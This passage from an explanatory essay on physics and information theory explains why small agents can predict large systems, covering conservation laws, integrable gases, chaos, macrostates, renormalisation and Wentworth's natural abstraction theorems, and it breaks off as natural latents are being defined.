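The seven conserved quantities became five numbers per cell, with none for angular momentum. Głódkowski (2026) explains why in *Effective theories for many-body systems with nonuniform symmetries*. A particle's angular momentum depends on its position as well as its motion, so in a fluid its conservation only restricts how momentum flows and gives the agent nothing new to track.

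Głódkowski also studies systems that conserve the dipole moment, which is the sum of each particle's charge times its position. Atoms in a steeply tilted row of traps approximately conserve it, because one atom can hop down only if another hops up to absorb the energy. A single particle can't move on its own, and density differences even out much more slowly. In the simplest case, the time this takes grows with the fourth power of the distance instead of the square. An additional conservation law can therefore help an agent without requiring more memory, because the same densities take longer to change.

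Other quantities change slowly even though no exact conservation law protects them. A mixture of hydrogen and oxygen at room temperature can keep its composition for years if nothing ignites it. An agent that tracks only the mixture's energy and atoms will predict its behaviour badly. *Developments in quasihydrodynamics* (2024) recommends keeping such a quantity in the description as "quasi-conserved" if it decays much more slowly than everything else. *On the relaxation dynamics of non-equilibrium quantum systems* (2026) traces some of these quantities to weakly broken symmetries, whose charges outlast the microscopic correlations around them. Glorioso and Liu mention another source, which is closeness to a critical point. Near the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, for example, its magnetisation settles very slowly.

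The agent needs to track the quantities that change slowly, and exact conservation laws are the most dependable way to find them. These laws guarantee slow change on large enough scales, whatever the microscopic forces are.

### Systems that conserve too much

Integrable systems have as many independent conserved quantities as they have particles or sites, and physicists have built some of these systems in the laboratory.

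The best-known experiment is the quantum Newton's cradle, by Toshiya Kinoshita, Trevor Wenger and David Weiss. They used laser light to make an array of narrow tubes, each holding between 40 and 250 very cold rubidium atoms that could move only along its length. They set half the atoms in each tube moving one way and half the other, so the two groups repeatedly swung out, came back and collided. After thousands of collisions, the atoms still hadn't settled into the usual bell-shaped distribution of velocities. *Prethermalization and universal dynamics in near-integrable quantum systems* (2016) reports that when the experimenters prepared the same starting state without the tubes, letting the atoms move in three dimensions, the gas settled into that distribution within a few collisions.

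In the article by Penn State, where the experiment took place, Weiss's group compares the atoms to the desk toy with five steel balls, in which the balls exchange momentum but the set of momentum values stays the same. The equations for the two rolling balls show how this happens. If both balls weigh 1 kg, the only solutions are that they keep their velocities or swap them. The list of velocities was 4 and 0 before the collision, and it is 4 and 0 afterwards. With balls of 1 and 3 kg, it changed from 4 and 0 to −2 and 2. A line of identical particles that meet two at a time therefore preserves every entry in its list of velocities. In two or three dimensions, a collision can also change the directions, and the list soon becomes scrambled. (The real atoms obey quantum mechanics and move in a trap that slightly disturbs the pattern, but Kerr and Kheruntsyan (2023), in *The Theory of Generalised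 Hydrodynamics for the One-Dimensional Bose Gas*, attribute the result to the same kind of conservation.)

An agent who described this gas by its energy and number of atoms would predict the wrong velocities. Rigol, Dunjko and colleagues, in *Relaxation in a Completely Integrable Many-Body Quantum System*, proposed a replacement, the generalised Gibbs ensemble. Ordinary statistical mechanics describes equilibrium by the most random distribution over microstates that has the right energy and number of particles. Rigol and colleagues keep the recipe but require the right value for every conserved quantity I_1, I_2 and so on:

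ρ = (1/Z) exp(−λ_1 I_1 − λ_2 I_2 − …)

Here ρ is the distribution, Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and the starting state determines each λ. They tested this by simulating 30 atoms on a row of 600 sites, starting from a momentum distribution with four separate peaks. The atoms settled down, but the four peaks remained, and the formula predicted their final shape to within the width of the plotted line. The formula needed 600 values of λ, one for each site.

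Six hundred conserved values is many more than two, but far fewer than the number of ways to arrange 30 atoms on 600 sites, about 4 × 10^50. The 600 values may not be independent in practice. Vidmar and Rigol (2016), in *Generalized Gibbs ensemble in integrable lattice models*, find that the conserved values lie on a smooth curve for several starting states, and that in their model of atoms on a lattice the curve keeps its shape as the system grows. An agent could store a few dozen points on the curve instead of all 600 values. Away from equilibrium, the agent has to store more because it needs such a curve at every place. Kerr and Kheruntsyan contrast this with the ordinary fluid equations for a gas on a line, which track three densities.

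Bastianello, Tikan and colleagues (2025), in *Observation of a generalized Gibbs ensemble in photonics*, found the same behaviour in light. They sent randomly fluctuating light through 900 metres of optical fibre, in conditions where the equation governing the light is very nearly integrable, and compared 1,000 recordings from before the fibre with 1,000 from after it. The curve that encodes all the conserved quantities was the same on average at both ends. It also correctly predicted how often the light would reach each level of brightness, apart from some discrepancies at low power, which they attributed mainly to the limited resolution of their instrument. They needed more than a power meter for this, because they had to record both the strength and the phase of the light wave within a fraction of a trillionth of a second.

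Perfectly integrable systems are rare, which helps small agents. *Dipolar physics* (2022) describes a version of the cradle made with dysprosium atoms, which act on each other like small magnets. This extra force breaks the integrability, and the experimenters saw the gas relax. *Crossover from generalized to conventional hydrodynamics in nearly integrable systems* (2026) calculates that any quantity no longer conserved under such a disturbance decays exponentially, and that the ordinary fluid equations apply again after long enough. Until then, the agent needs to track the longer list of quantities.

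### Chaotic systems

An ordinary gas, at the other extreme, has few conserved quantities and amplifies small errors so fast that information about its starting state beyond these quantities soon becomes useless. In the snapshot of the litre of air, 32 bits pin down each molecule's position to about 0.02 nanometres, roughly a sixteenth of its width. When the molecule hits another, an error of that size can change its direction by several degrees. Over the 70 nanometres to the next collision, this grows into an error of several nanometres, more than ten times the width of a molecule. Predictions from the snapshot are therefore wrong by the second collision, less than a nanosecond after the snapshot.

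Kerr and Kheruntsyan note that the classical explanation of why systems reach thermal equilibrium relies on chaos and mixing, which make a system explore all the states open to it evenly from almost any starting point. Two bottles of gas with the same energy and number of molecules therefore soon become indistinguishable to any ordinary instrument, which helps an agent that wants to know the pressure.

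Chaos is a problem for an agent when it affects the things the agent cares about. Winds and clouds are chaotic, so the five numbers per cell are hard to predict more than a week or two ahead. The total energy of the atmosphere limits how violent storms can be, but knowing it doesn't help anyone predict whether it will rain on Thursday.

### Friction, discrete steps and an expanding universe

If we ignore gravity, a stone moving sideways through syrup obeys m dv/dt = −bv, where b measures how thick the syrup is. This law is the same at every time and place, yet the stone loses energy and momentum. Noether's theorem doesn't apply to the stone alone, because the equation leaves out the syrup molecules that receive what the stone loses. Energy and momentum are still conserved for the stone and syrup together. We can recover conservation of momentum from the equation, which implies that mv + bx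 is constant, where x is the distance travelled and bx is the momentum that has passed into the syrup. A 1 kg stone that enters at 2 m/s, with b equal to 4 kg per second, therefore stops after half a metre.

An agent sees friction when energy moves from the few variables it tracks into the many it doesn't. Glorioso and Liu call such processes notoriously difficult to describe with an action. Their method uses two copies of the system's history, one running forwards in time and one backwards, and yields the equations of fluids with friction included.

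The theorem is harder to apply to discrete worlds. In the Game of Life, you can't shift a pattern by half a square or run the game for half a step, so its shift symmetries aren't continuous. It has no counterpart of energy or momentum, and even the number of live cells isn't constant, since a live cell with no live neighbours dies at the next step. Some cellular automata do have conserved quantities, but these come from their particular rules (a later section covers how rare this is).

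Energy conservation is also hard to apply to the universe as a whole. For light crossing an expanding universe, the Lagrangian depends explicitly on time, and the light loses energy as the expansion stretches it. Light from the early universe has about 1/1,100 of the energy it started with, and physicists don't agree on where the rest has gone. In general relativity, the expansion is part of the state, and the law is unchanged by any smooth relabelling of places and times. These relabellings form a much larger family of symmetries than shifts and rotations, because specifying one takes whole functions rather than a few numbers. Noether's second theorem covers such families. *The Noether theorems in context* (2020) relates that in early 1918 Noether found in this theorem the reason physicists were having such difficulty interpreting energy conservation in Einstein's theory. She called energy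 equations like that theory's "improper" because they follow from identities that hold for mathematical reasons, and she called those of classical mechanics and special relativity "proper" laws.

An agent on Earth can ignore this, because at the universe's current rate of expansion, light loses only about two parts in 10^18 of its energy each second, far less than any power meter can detect. Energy conservation is therefore inexact, like the approximate symmetries in the previous section, but its error is unusually small.

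### Which conserved quantities help

If a law conserved every function of the state, nothing would ever change, and prediction would be trivial because tomorrow would be exactly like today. But an agent could predict only the parts of the world it had already looked at, and it would need a separate record of each. If a law instead conserved nothing and mixed everything thoroughly, the agent would need no records, because nothing it measured today would help it predict next week's measurements, and it could learn only the long-run averages.

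A system of a few bodies is easiest to predict when it has as many conserved quantities as possible. A single planet orbiting the Sun has six position and velocity coordinates, and five constants of its motion fix the size, shape and orientation of its orbit, so only its place along the orbit changes. But a gas of 10^22 molecules is easier to predict when it conserves only a handful of quantities and everything else mixes quickly, because an agent may have to measure and store every quantity the gas conserves.

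Counting conserved quantities doesn't show how many are worth tracking, because some are useless. Whether a sealed bottle contains an odd or even number of molecules never changes, but no pressure gauge responds to it. An isolated quantum system has an enormous number of conserved quantities, because the probability of finding it in each of its states of definite energy stays constant. Vidmar and Rigol use these probabilities for an exact description of where a system settles, but a row of 20 sites with two states each has 1,048,576 of them. The generalised Gibbs ensemble needs 20 numbers for the same row, and ordinary statistical mechanics needs one or two.

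The quantities that small agents use, such as energy, momentum and the number of particles, are sums of contributions from each small region. A thermometer in one corner of a room can measure the local share of the energy without any information about the rest of the room, and that share changes only when energy crosses the boundary of the corner. By contrast, most of the 600 quantities that Rigol and colleagues needed become complicated combinations of many atoms at once when written in terms of the real atoms, so an agent with a thermometer can't measure them.

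## Why most microscopic detail can be ignored

An agent that tracks only energy, momentum and particle number discards nearly everything about the molecules. It can predict those quantities only if the discarded detail doesn't affect them. If tomorrow's temperature depended on exactly which molecules were moving fast today, today's thermometer reading would be little help in predicting it.

### When a macrostate predicts its own future

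A macrostate is good if its present value predicts its future as well as the full microstate would. If X is the microstate and Z is the macrostate, the condition is

I(X now; Z later) = I(Z now; Z later)

The left side can't be smaller than the right, because anyone who knows X can work out Z. If the two sides are equal, the extra detail in X doesn't help predict Z, though it may be useful for other purposes.

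Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, apply nearly the same condition (they also let the agent use past values of Z) to the Ehrenfest model, a simplified gas in two connected chambers. In its simplest version, one random molecule moves to the other chamber at each step. If 30 of 40 molecules are on the left, the left chamber loses a molecule with probability 3/4 and gains one with probability 1/4, whichever 30 they are. Recording which chamber each molecule is in takes 40 bits. Recording only the number on the left takes less than 6 bits, because it has 41 possible values, and this predicts the next number just as well as the full record does. But the condition fails if you record only which chamber has more molecules, because the left chamber can lose its majority at the next step if it has 21 molecules but not if it has 39.

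Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, describe how observers can arrive at a good macrostate. They start with whatever they can measure and care about. If past measurements improve the forecast even when the present ones are known, they add variables until the past stops helping. For example, a magnet's response to an applied field depends on earlier fields, but an observer who also measures the current magnetisation can ignore that history. Shalizi and Moore conclude that macrostates are partly subjective, because observers choose what to predict, and partly objective, because the physics then determines what they have to track. Someone who cares about a room's average temperature will end up with a different macrostate from someone who cares about its draughts, and both can be good.

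Some macrostates pass this test and are still useless. If you lump all microstates into one macrostate, you can be certain the system will still be in it tomorrow. Rosas and colleagues point out that pure noise passes too, because even knowing the microstate doesn't help you predict it. So an agent also needs a macrostate that carries a lot of information about the future. Shalizi and Moore measure this by the fraction of the information in a state that affects what happens next. For a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature, they calculate that specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 are still informative a millisecond later, a fraction of 0.87. Specifying the microstate takes 6.6 × 10^20 bits, and only half of them are still informative after a nanosecond. Over a millisecond the fraction would be practically zero.

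Discarding detail also makes learning possible. Chibbaro and Vulpiani's waiting times show that a detailed state rarely recurs. Li argues that grouping states makes situations recur often enough for an agent to learn what follows them.

### Exact and approximate macrostates

Outside simple models, a short macrostate rarely passes the test exactly. The ring of 20 components from the section on symmetry is a small Ising model, the standard toy model of a magnet, in which each component is a "spin" that points up or down and neighbours tend to agree. Rosas and colleagues show that the energy of an Ising model predicts its own future, but they assume that swapping any two spins leaves the energy unchanged, so each spin must interact equally with all the others. On the ring, where only neighbours interact, the result fails. One down spin among 19 up has the same energy as three adjacent down spins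 among 17 up, because both arrangements have two links whose ends disagree. A single flip can lower the energy of the first arrangement but not the second. *Scalable learning of macroscopic stochastic dynamics* (2025) reports that the magnetisation, which is the sum of all the spins, doesn't determine its own future in the Ising model without additional variables either.

A simplified description may need so many extra variables that it is no smaller than the original. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (2026) gives the example of a tiny neural network with two adjustable weights, whose output is their product. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same output as weights of 2 and 1/2, but in training towards a target of 2, the output at first rises at a rate of 2 with the first pair and 4.25 with the second. To predict the output you also need the sum of the squared weights, which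 leaves you tracking as many numbers as there were weights. But in a larger example, an equation in 15 quantities reproduces the training of a network with 720 parameters almost to the precision of the computer.

Symmetry is one reason why good macrostates exist. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, proves that if a dynamical law treats certain microstates alike, an agent can group them together and predict the next group from the current one alone. In the Ehrenfest model, renumbering the molecules doesn't affect the dynamics, so an agent can ignore the numbering and track only how many molecules are in each chamber. Rosas tested the idea on simulated networks of 20 × 20 neurons that stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Summaries that ignored some or all of the rotations and reflections predicted their own state 250 steps later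 much better than random summaries of the same size. This was a fairly easy test, because he built the symmetry into the stored patterns and random summaries are a weak baseline.

To make a forecast, a small agent doesn't need a macrostate to add anything to what the microstate causes. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) objects that a macrostate can pass tests like these without adding anything, which is a fair point about causation.

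### Removing every second spin

Detail can also lose its influence gradually as the agent looks at larger scales. Physicists calculate this loss with the renormalisation group, which repeatedly removes the finest detail and finds the law that the remaining variables obey. For an infinite chain of Ising spins, the calculation takes a few lines.

Each spin s is +1 (up) or −1 (down). The coupling K is the strength of the interaction between neighbours divided by the temperature, in suitable units. Each pair of neighbours s and s′ contributes a factor e^(K s s′) to the probability of an arrangement, so pairs that agree are more likely. Take three consecutive spins a, b and c. An observer who can't see b has to add up the two possibilities for it:

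e^(K(a + c)) + e^(−K(a + c))

If a and c agree, this equals 2 cosh 2K, and if they disagree, it equals 2. The spins a and c therefore behave exactly like neighbours with a new coupling K′. For neighbours with that coupling, agreement is e^(2K′) times as likely as disagreement, so e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, which we can rearrange to

tanh K′ = tanh² K

If K starts at 1, removing every second spin reduces it to 0.66. Repeating this three more times reduces it to 0.35, then 0.11, then 0.013. The remaining spins, which were originally 16 sites apart, are now almost independent. An observer who sees only every 16th spin could therefore model those spins as coin tosses with little error.

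Now suppose the links alternate between two strengths, K₁ and K₂. Each pair of surviving spins has one link of each kind between them, so after one round every coupling satisfies tanh K′ = tanh K₁ × tanh K₂, and the alternation has disappeared. A chain that alternated between 1 and 0.5 then looks the same as one that had a coupling of 0.68 throughout. Someone who sees only every second spin can't tell which chain it is, and doesn't need to know to predict those spins.

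### Relevant parameters and universality

A parameter is irrelevant if small changes in it shrink at larger scales, and relevant if they grow. The difference between K₁ and K₂ is irrelevant, but the temperature of a very cold chain is relevant. At absolute zero, all the spins agree and tanh K is 1. Slightly above it, tanh K is 1 − ε, where ε is tiny. One round of thinning changes this to (1 − ε)², or about 1 − 2ε, so the departure from perfect order doubles. If ε is 0.001, neighbours almost always agree, but the correlation between spins 1,000 sites apart is only about 0.37.

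In two or three dimensions, removing spins creates new interactions between more distant ones, so physicists usually have to approximate. These magnets also have a critical temperature, at which patches of aligned spins occur in every size. The Ising model has only two relevant parameters there, the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of any outside magnetic field.

Systems with very different components can therefore behave alike near their critical points, a phenomenon physicists call universality. As a magnet warms towards its critical temperature T_c, its magnetisation falls to zero in proportion to (T_c − T)^β. The difference in density between a liquid and its vapour follows the same formula as they warm towards their own critical temperature. Measurements give a β of about 0.33 both for fluids such as xenon and sulphur hexafluoride and for manganese fluoride, a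 crystal whose atomic magnets line up along a single axis. Calculations for the three-dimensional Ising model give 0.326. In all of these systems, coming eight times closer to the critical temperature roughly halves the magnetisation or the density difference.

Critical temperatures differ between materials, at about 290 kelvin for xenon, 319 for sulphur hexafluoride and 67 for manganese fluoride, so an agent has to measure each one. The exponent β can also differ. It is closer to 0.38 in nickel, where the magnetisation can point in any direction, and exactly 1/8 in the two-dimensional Ising model. It depends on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of whatever is lining up, but hardly at all on the forces between the atoms.

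### How few parameter combinations matter

A good macrostate reduces what an agent has to record about the state, which *Invariance before structure* (2026) calls state-space compression. Universality also reduces what the agent has to know about the law, which the paper calls parameter-space compression. Machta, Chachra and colleagues measured parameter-space compression in two models in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013). They calculated the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in its parameters. Each eigenvalue belongs to one combination of parameters, and a combination whose eigenvalue is 10^10 times smaller takes 10^10 times more data to measure.

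In Machta and colleagues' first model, particles start at one site in a row. At each step, a particle stays where it is or hops up to three sites to the left or right. Seven parameters set the chances of these moves. An observer who looks after a single step can measure all seven equally well. After many steps, a few combinations of the parameters largely determine how the particles are distributed. By the formula they derive, waiting 100 times longer reduces the data needed to measure the rate at which particles appear or vanish by a factor of 1,000, and the data needed to measure their average drift by a factor of 10. It increases the data needed to measure the diffusion constant, which sets how fast the particles spread, by a factor of 10. The increase is 1,000-fold for the next combination, which makes the distribution lopsided, and 100,000-fold for the one after that.

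If the number of particles is conserved and left-right symmetry rules out drift, only the diffusion constant still matters. For example, particles that choose among all seven moves with equal probability spread out as fast as particles that always jump two sites, left or right, on a coin toss. After 100 steps, both groups form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 sites, and an observer who can't resolve a few neighbouring sites can't tell them apart. Similarly, Machta and colleagues point out that describing how something diffuses through water doesn't require knowing the bond angle of a water molecule, and that the angle can't be worked out from the diffusion rate.

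Their second model was a 64 × 64 Ising grid at its critical temperature, with 13 parameters: an external field and 12 couplings between nearby spins. They repeatedly hid half of the remaining spins and recalculated the matrix. The two largest eigenvalues, which correspond to the temperature and the field, barely shrank, while the others fell with every round. They add that the usual Ising model, in which only nearest neighbours interact, describes a real magnet poorly at the level of single spins. It works at large scales because its errors are in the parameters that stop mattering there.

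Machta and colleagues find a similar range of eigenvalues in models from other fields, including one of signalling inside cells. But those models often have no clear gap between a microscopic and a macroscopic scale, so nobody has a systematic way to simplify them, like the renormalisation group in physics. An agent may be able to predict a cell's behaviour from a few combinations of parameters without being able to describe those combinations in simple terms.

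### What classical predictability needs

These calculations start from an orderly law and well-behaved probabilities. Hartle asks what the universe itself must be like for approximately deterministic laws, such as Newton's, to work in a quantum world. He starts with an exact result about a single quantum particle, due to Paul Ehrenfest:

m d²⟨x⟩/dt² = −⟨dV/dx⟩

The angle brackets stand for averages over the particle's quantum state, and V is the potential energy. The average force generally depends on the whole quantum state, so the equation becomes Newton's law only if the average force is nearly equal to the force at the average position.

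The force on a particle in a potential V = x⁴ is proportional to x³. If the particle's position is spread in a bell curve of width σ around a distance d, the average of x³ is d³ + 3dσ². Newton's law, which uses only the force at d, is wrong by 0.03 per cent when σ is one per cent of d, but when σ equals d the average force is four times what the law gives.

Hartle draws four requirements from this one-particle example. The Hamiltonian must be of a kind that leads to an equation of motion. The state must be special, typically a narrow wave packet. The agent must follow the right variable, here position, and follow it coarsely, as an average. He expects the same to hold for the universe as a whole, so that a typical Hamiltonian with a typical initial state would produce no classical world. The example doesn't prove this, but it shows that a suitable Hamiltonian is not enough without a suitable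 state.

Hartle also attributes the nearly isolated subsystems that most sciences study to local interactions and a smooth early universe. Many of these subsystems resemble one another, which spares agents a lot of measurement. Members of a species are alike because they share ancestors, and galaxies are alike because they formed in similar circumstances everywhere. Black holes are the extreme case, because under Einstein's theory they end up alike however differently they formed. According to Hartle, the separation of scales also let physicists discover the laws in stages. They could work out the motion of planets before they knew about atoms, and the motion of electrons in atoms before they knew about quarks.

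### Where small causes grow large

In some systems, microscopic differences grow until they affect large-scale behavior. *Prediction* (Sornette and Osorio, 2010) gives the standard rule that two nearly identical states of a chaotic system stay close for a time of roughly 1/λ, where λ, the largest Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which small errors grow. Better measurements extend the forecast only in proportion to the logarithm of the improvement.

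In weather forecasts, errors in the large-scale winds double about every two days. An error that starts at one per cent of the difference between two random days of the same season needs between six and seven doublings to reach 100 per cent, so the forecast becomes worthless after about 13 days. Halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by at most two days, and in practice by less, because errors in smaller features such as thunderstorms double within hours and then spread to larger ones. Some things remain predictable for longer. Forecasters can often predict El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that changes rainfall around the world, six months or more ahead. Anyone can predict that Paris will be about 15 degrees warmer in July than in January, even ten years from now.

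The 1/λ rule must be used carefully because errors grow at different rates on different scales. The forecast for the molecules in the litre of air failed almost at once, but errors in their positions stop growing once the positions are completely unknown, and by then these errors have hardly affected the wind.

Turbulence connects the scales. Rupe and Crutchfield (2023), in *On Principles of Emergent Organization*, describe how it amplifies microscopic fluctuations exponentially fast until they are visible. An argument that goes back to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gives a rough limit on prediction. In fully developed turbulence, an eddy half as wide lasts about 0.63 times as long. Suppose that errors in eddies of one size spoil the forecast for eddies twice that size within about one lifetime of the larger ones. If the largest eddies last a time T, errors that start at the smallest scale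 reach them after

T + 0.63T + 0.63²T + … ≈ 2.7T

Measuring ever smaller eddies adds almost nothing to how far ahead we can forecast, because the lifetimes of successively smaller eddies add up to a finite total. In a stream whose largest eddies last five seconds, a forecast of the individual eddies fails after about 14 seconds.

Averages stay predictable for much longer than details do. Engineers can predict the pressure lost along a pipe full of turbulent water to within roughly ten per cent, for as long as the pump runs. Sornette and Osorio add that large vortices can organise a flow and make its large-scale motion more predictable than a simple picture of chaos suggests. Jupiter's Great Red Spot, a storm wider than the Earth, has lasted since at least the nineteenth century. Rupe and Crutchfield stress, however, that no general theory predicts which patterns will form far from equilibrium.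 Theory correctly predicts when a thin layer of fluid heated from below will start to circulate, but nobody could have derived the Great Red Spot in the same way.

Critical points are also difficult because fluctuations near them are correlated over longer distances, so an average covers fewer independent regions and is less reliable. In a simple fluid ten per cent above its critical temperature, fluctuations are correlated over less than a nanometre, so a cubic millimetre contains about 10^18 independent regions and its density varies by roughly one part in a billion. Within a millionth of the critical temperature, the correlations extend over about a micrometre, which is longer than the wavelength of visible light, so the fluid turns cloudy. An agent can still predict the critical exponents and the statistics of the fluctuations for as long as the temperature holds steady, but not where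 a particular dense patch will appear. Large patches do change slowly. In simple spin models, a patch twice as wide lasts about four times as long. Few agents have to deal with this, because a fluid comes that close to its critical point only if someone adjusts it very carefully.

A genetic mutation doesn't average out, because cells copy it. One wrong letter of DNA in a sperm or egg cell can change a whole body and be passed on to its descendants. Each child is born with around 60 or 70 new single-letter mutations, and although nobody can predict which ones, the number of cases of a genetic condition across a large population is predictable. Achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, affects about one birth in 25,000, and about four in five cases come from a new mutation, nearly always at the same letter. A country with 700,000 births a year can expect about 22 cases from new mutations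 each year, give or take five, for decades if the mutation rate and the ages of parents don't change much.

A mutation's fate is predictable only when many individuals carry it. A new mutation that gives its carriers one per cent more surviving offspring has only about a two per cent chance of spreading through a large population, because it usually dies out by chance within the first few generations. If it reaches thousands of carriers, chance differences among them largely average out, and biologists can calculate its spread from the one per cent advantage as long as that advantage lasts.

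## Natural abstractions and the theorems about them

A mouse fleeing from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is running, but not how each of its hairs is moving. To predict a gear in a gearbox, you need its speed of rotation and can ignore the vibration of its atoms. Cats and gears have good macrostates, although nobody has derived them from conservation laws or with the renormalisation group. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has been looking for a general explanation since about 2020. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.)

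His natural abstraction hypothesis consists of two claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system carries all the information relevant far away, which can mean distant in space, much later in time, or many causal steps removed. The second is that a wide variety of agents, including humans, will learn to use approximately the same summaries. This section deals with the first claim, and the next covers the evidence about agents.

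Wentworth is interested in natural abstractions because people care about things like apples and music, not about arrangements of particles. Making an AI system respect what people care about requires knowing what these high-level things are and whether the system has concepts of them. He planned to test the hypothesis on real neural networks, but directly calculating which information about a large system reaches distant places takes far too much computation, so he looked for theorems that would narrow the search.

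### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth treats the world as a game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line and the last one announces what is left of it. Because physics is local, a toaster can affect a thermometer across the kitchen only through the layers of air in between.

Each layer is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once you know the values on the blanket, learning more about the inside doesn't help you predict the outside. The complete history of a thin shell of air around the toaster is an example. A series of larger and larger shells forms a chain M0 → M1 → M2 → …, in which each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it. The information that a layer shares with the starting point can therefore never increase:

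I(M0; M1) ≥ I(M0; M2) ≥ I(M0; M3) ≥ … ≥ 0

Since it can't fall below zero either, it has to level off.

Suppose the message is the result of tossing a penny and a dime. Every player passes on the penny's result perfectly but gets the dime's result wrong one time in a hundred. The first copy shares 1.92 bits of information with the original message, the tenth shares 1.56, and the hundredth shares 1.01. The amount levels off at one bit, which is the penny's result.

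The Telephone Theorem describes what the surviving information must be like. Leon Lang, in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, states it for variables with finitely many values. Layers n and n + 1 carry the same amount of information about M0 exactly when there are functions f and g such that f(Mn) = g(Mn+1) with probability 1, and each function's value is as useful for predicting M0 as the entire layer it comes from. In the coin example, after many copies, both functions amount to reading off the penny.

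For the proof, let f(m) be the probabilities an observer should assign to the possible values of M0 after seeing that Mn = m, and define g in the same way for the next layer. The rules of mutual information give

I(M0; Mn) − I(M0; Mn+1) = I(M0; Mn | Mn+1)

The right-hand side is the information layer n adds about M0 for someone who already knows layer n + 1. If no information disappears between the layers, this is zero. Layer n + 1 never adds anything for someone who knows layer n, because everything in it about M0 came through layer n. An observer who sees either layer alone must therefore assign the same probabilities to M0 as an observer who sees both, so f(Mn) = g(Mn+1).

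In most real chains, the information keeps falling, but by less and less. Lawrence Chan, Lang and Erik Jenner, who reviewed Wentworth's theory in 2023, also wrote out a proof for this case. It shows that the probabilities observers assign at successive layers approach a limit.

### A box of gas and a piece of string

For a gas in a sealed, rigid and insulated box, the layers can be snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments. The energy, the number of molecules and the volume are the same in every snapshot, so they can carry information indefinitely. Wentworth argues that all other information about the starting state is eventually lost, because collisions amplify quantum uncertainty until it swamps that information. That would explain why these three numbers are the natural description of a gas. If the molecules conserved another quantity, as in the quantum Newton's cradle, the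 description would have to include it too.

The argument needs the quantum uncertainty. If the molecules obeyed Newton's laws exactly, each snapshot would determine all the earlier ones, so the information shared with the starting state would never fall. The theorem would then imply that the entire microstate survives. Real instruments take blurred snapshots, which do lose information. But these need not form a chain of the required kind, since an earlier blurred snapshot can add information to a later one, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

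Information can also survive without any quantity that passes perfectly from one layer to the next. In Wentworth's example, you cut two pieces of string to match the length of a third and throw the third away. You then cut two pieces to match each of the new ones, throw those away, and go on. Suppose each cut has an independent error of about 1 millimetre. If you had made only one copy each time, the typical error after 100 rounds would be 10 millimetres, and it would keep growing. But the average length of all the strings in a round does much better. The variance of its error, in square millimetres, is

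1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … < 1

so the average stays within about a millimetre of the original length forever. No two rounds have exactly the same average, but by the twentieth, when there are about a million strings, the next average typically differs by less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The theorem allows for this because the agreement between layers only has to become perfect in the limit. Wentworth suspects that every case of this sort involves an average over many independent errors, but he hasn't proved it.

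### How much the theorem shows

Lang first said, in what he called an uncharitable summary, that the mathematics seemed "pretty tautological", because information about the start can only be lost and the loss can't go on forever. He added that the result was still interesting and that the proof was not trivial to him. His complaint is fair for the levelling off, which takes one line to prove. The part about functions that agree is more useful, because it lets you look for long-range information by comparing neighbouring layers instead of working out one object's effect on everything around it.

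A more serious problem is that the theorem puts no limit on how many quantities survive. If a machine makes perfect copies of a photograph with a million pixels, and then perfect copies of the copies, all million pixels survive. A world that preserved everything would satisfy the Telephone Theorem as well as ours does, but would give small agents no help. Wentworth had written that his claim about the world was "basically proven" for worlds with local laws, though he noted that the dimension of the summary still needed work. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the claim is about low dimension, which the theorems don't address. Wentworth agreed that he had been overexcited. He had assumed from his experience with physics that few quantities would survive.

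So the evidence that useful summaries are short has to come from elsewhere. Some of it is in the previous two sections. An ordinary gas conserves only a few useful quantities, and most parameters of a magnet stop mattering at large scales. For cats and gears, the evidence is mainly that people can predict them from short descriptions.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also pointed out that the theorem is about infinitely many layers, while people use most abstractions at moderate distances. A gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but in another galaxy it is lost in the noise, along with the vibrations of the gear's atoms. A theory of abstractions should explain why information about the rotation travels farther than information about the vibrations, and the theorem can't do that because both are lost in the infinite limit. Wentworth accepted this criticism too and said he had been working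 on finite versions.

Another reader of his essay observed that people often lose information and get it back. If you mishear something, you can ask the speaker to repeat it a week later, and a scholar can recover a forgotten idea from an old manuscript. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a layer has to include everything through which the past can affect the future. The speaker's memory and the manuscript were therefore part of every layer in between. But the theorem is easy to misapply. A historian who counted only the books in circulation as the layer would wrongly conclude that the idea was gone for good.

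### Redundancy

The quantities that survive in the Telephone Theorem depend on which sequence of layers you choose. The layers can be shells around a toaster or snapshots of a gas, and one system can have many such sequences. Wentworth wanted a single summary for the whole system, so he looked for information that is repeated across its parts. For example, you can estimate the gear's speed from any small patch of its metal and use that speed to predict the motion of any other patch.

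He first defined redundant information as what stays the same under repeated resampling. With the genomes of many people, for example, we would remove one and draw a replacement at random from what the others make likely, then repeat this many times with a different genome each time. Where all the other genomes agree, the replacement will match them. Where ten per cent have a mutation, it will have the mutation with a probability of about ten per cent. By contrast, if the system is just a coin and a written record of its toss that is wrong ten per cent of the time, redrawing them alternately 20 times removes nearly all trace of the original toss.

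Wentworth sketched an argument that the information surviving resampling includes everything that could survive along any sequence of layers. Chan, Lang and Jenner formalised other parts of his theory but not this one, and doubted whether the argument could be proved as it stood. Resampling is also awkward in finite systems, where it usually erases all the information if repeated for long enough. Most of the later theorems use a simpler definition.

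### Natural latents

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations, such as the bias of a coin. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines a natural latent by two conditions, stated here for observations that come in two parts, X1 and X2.

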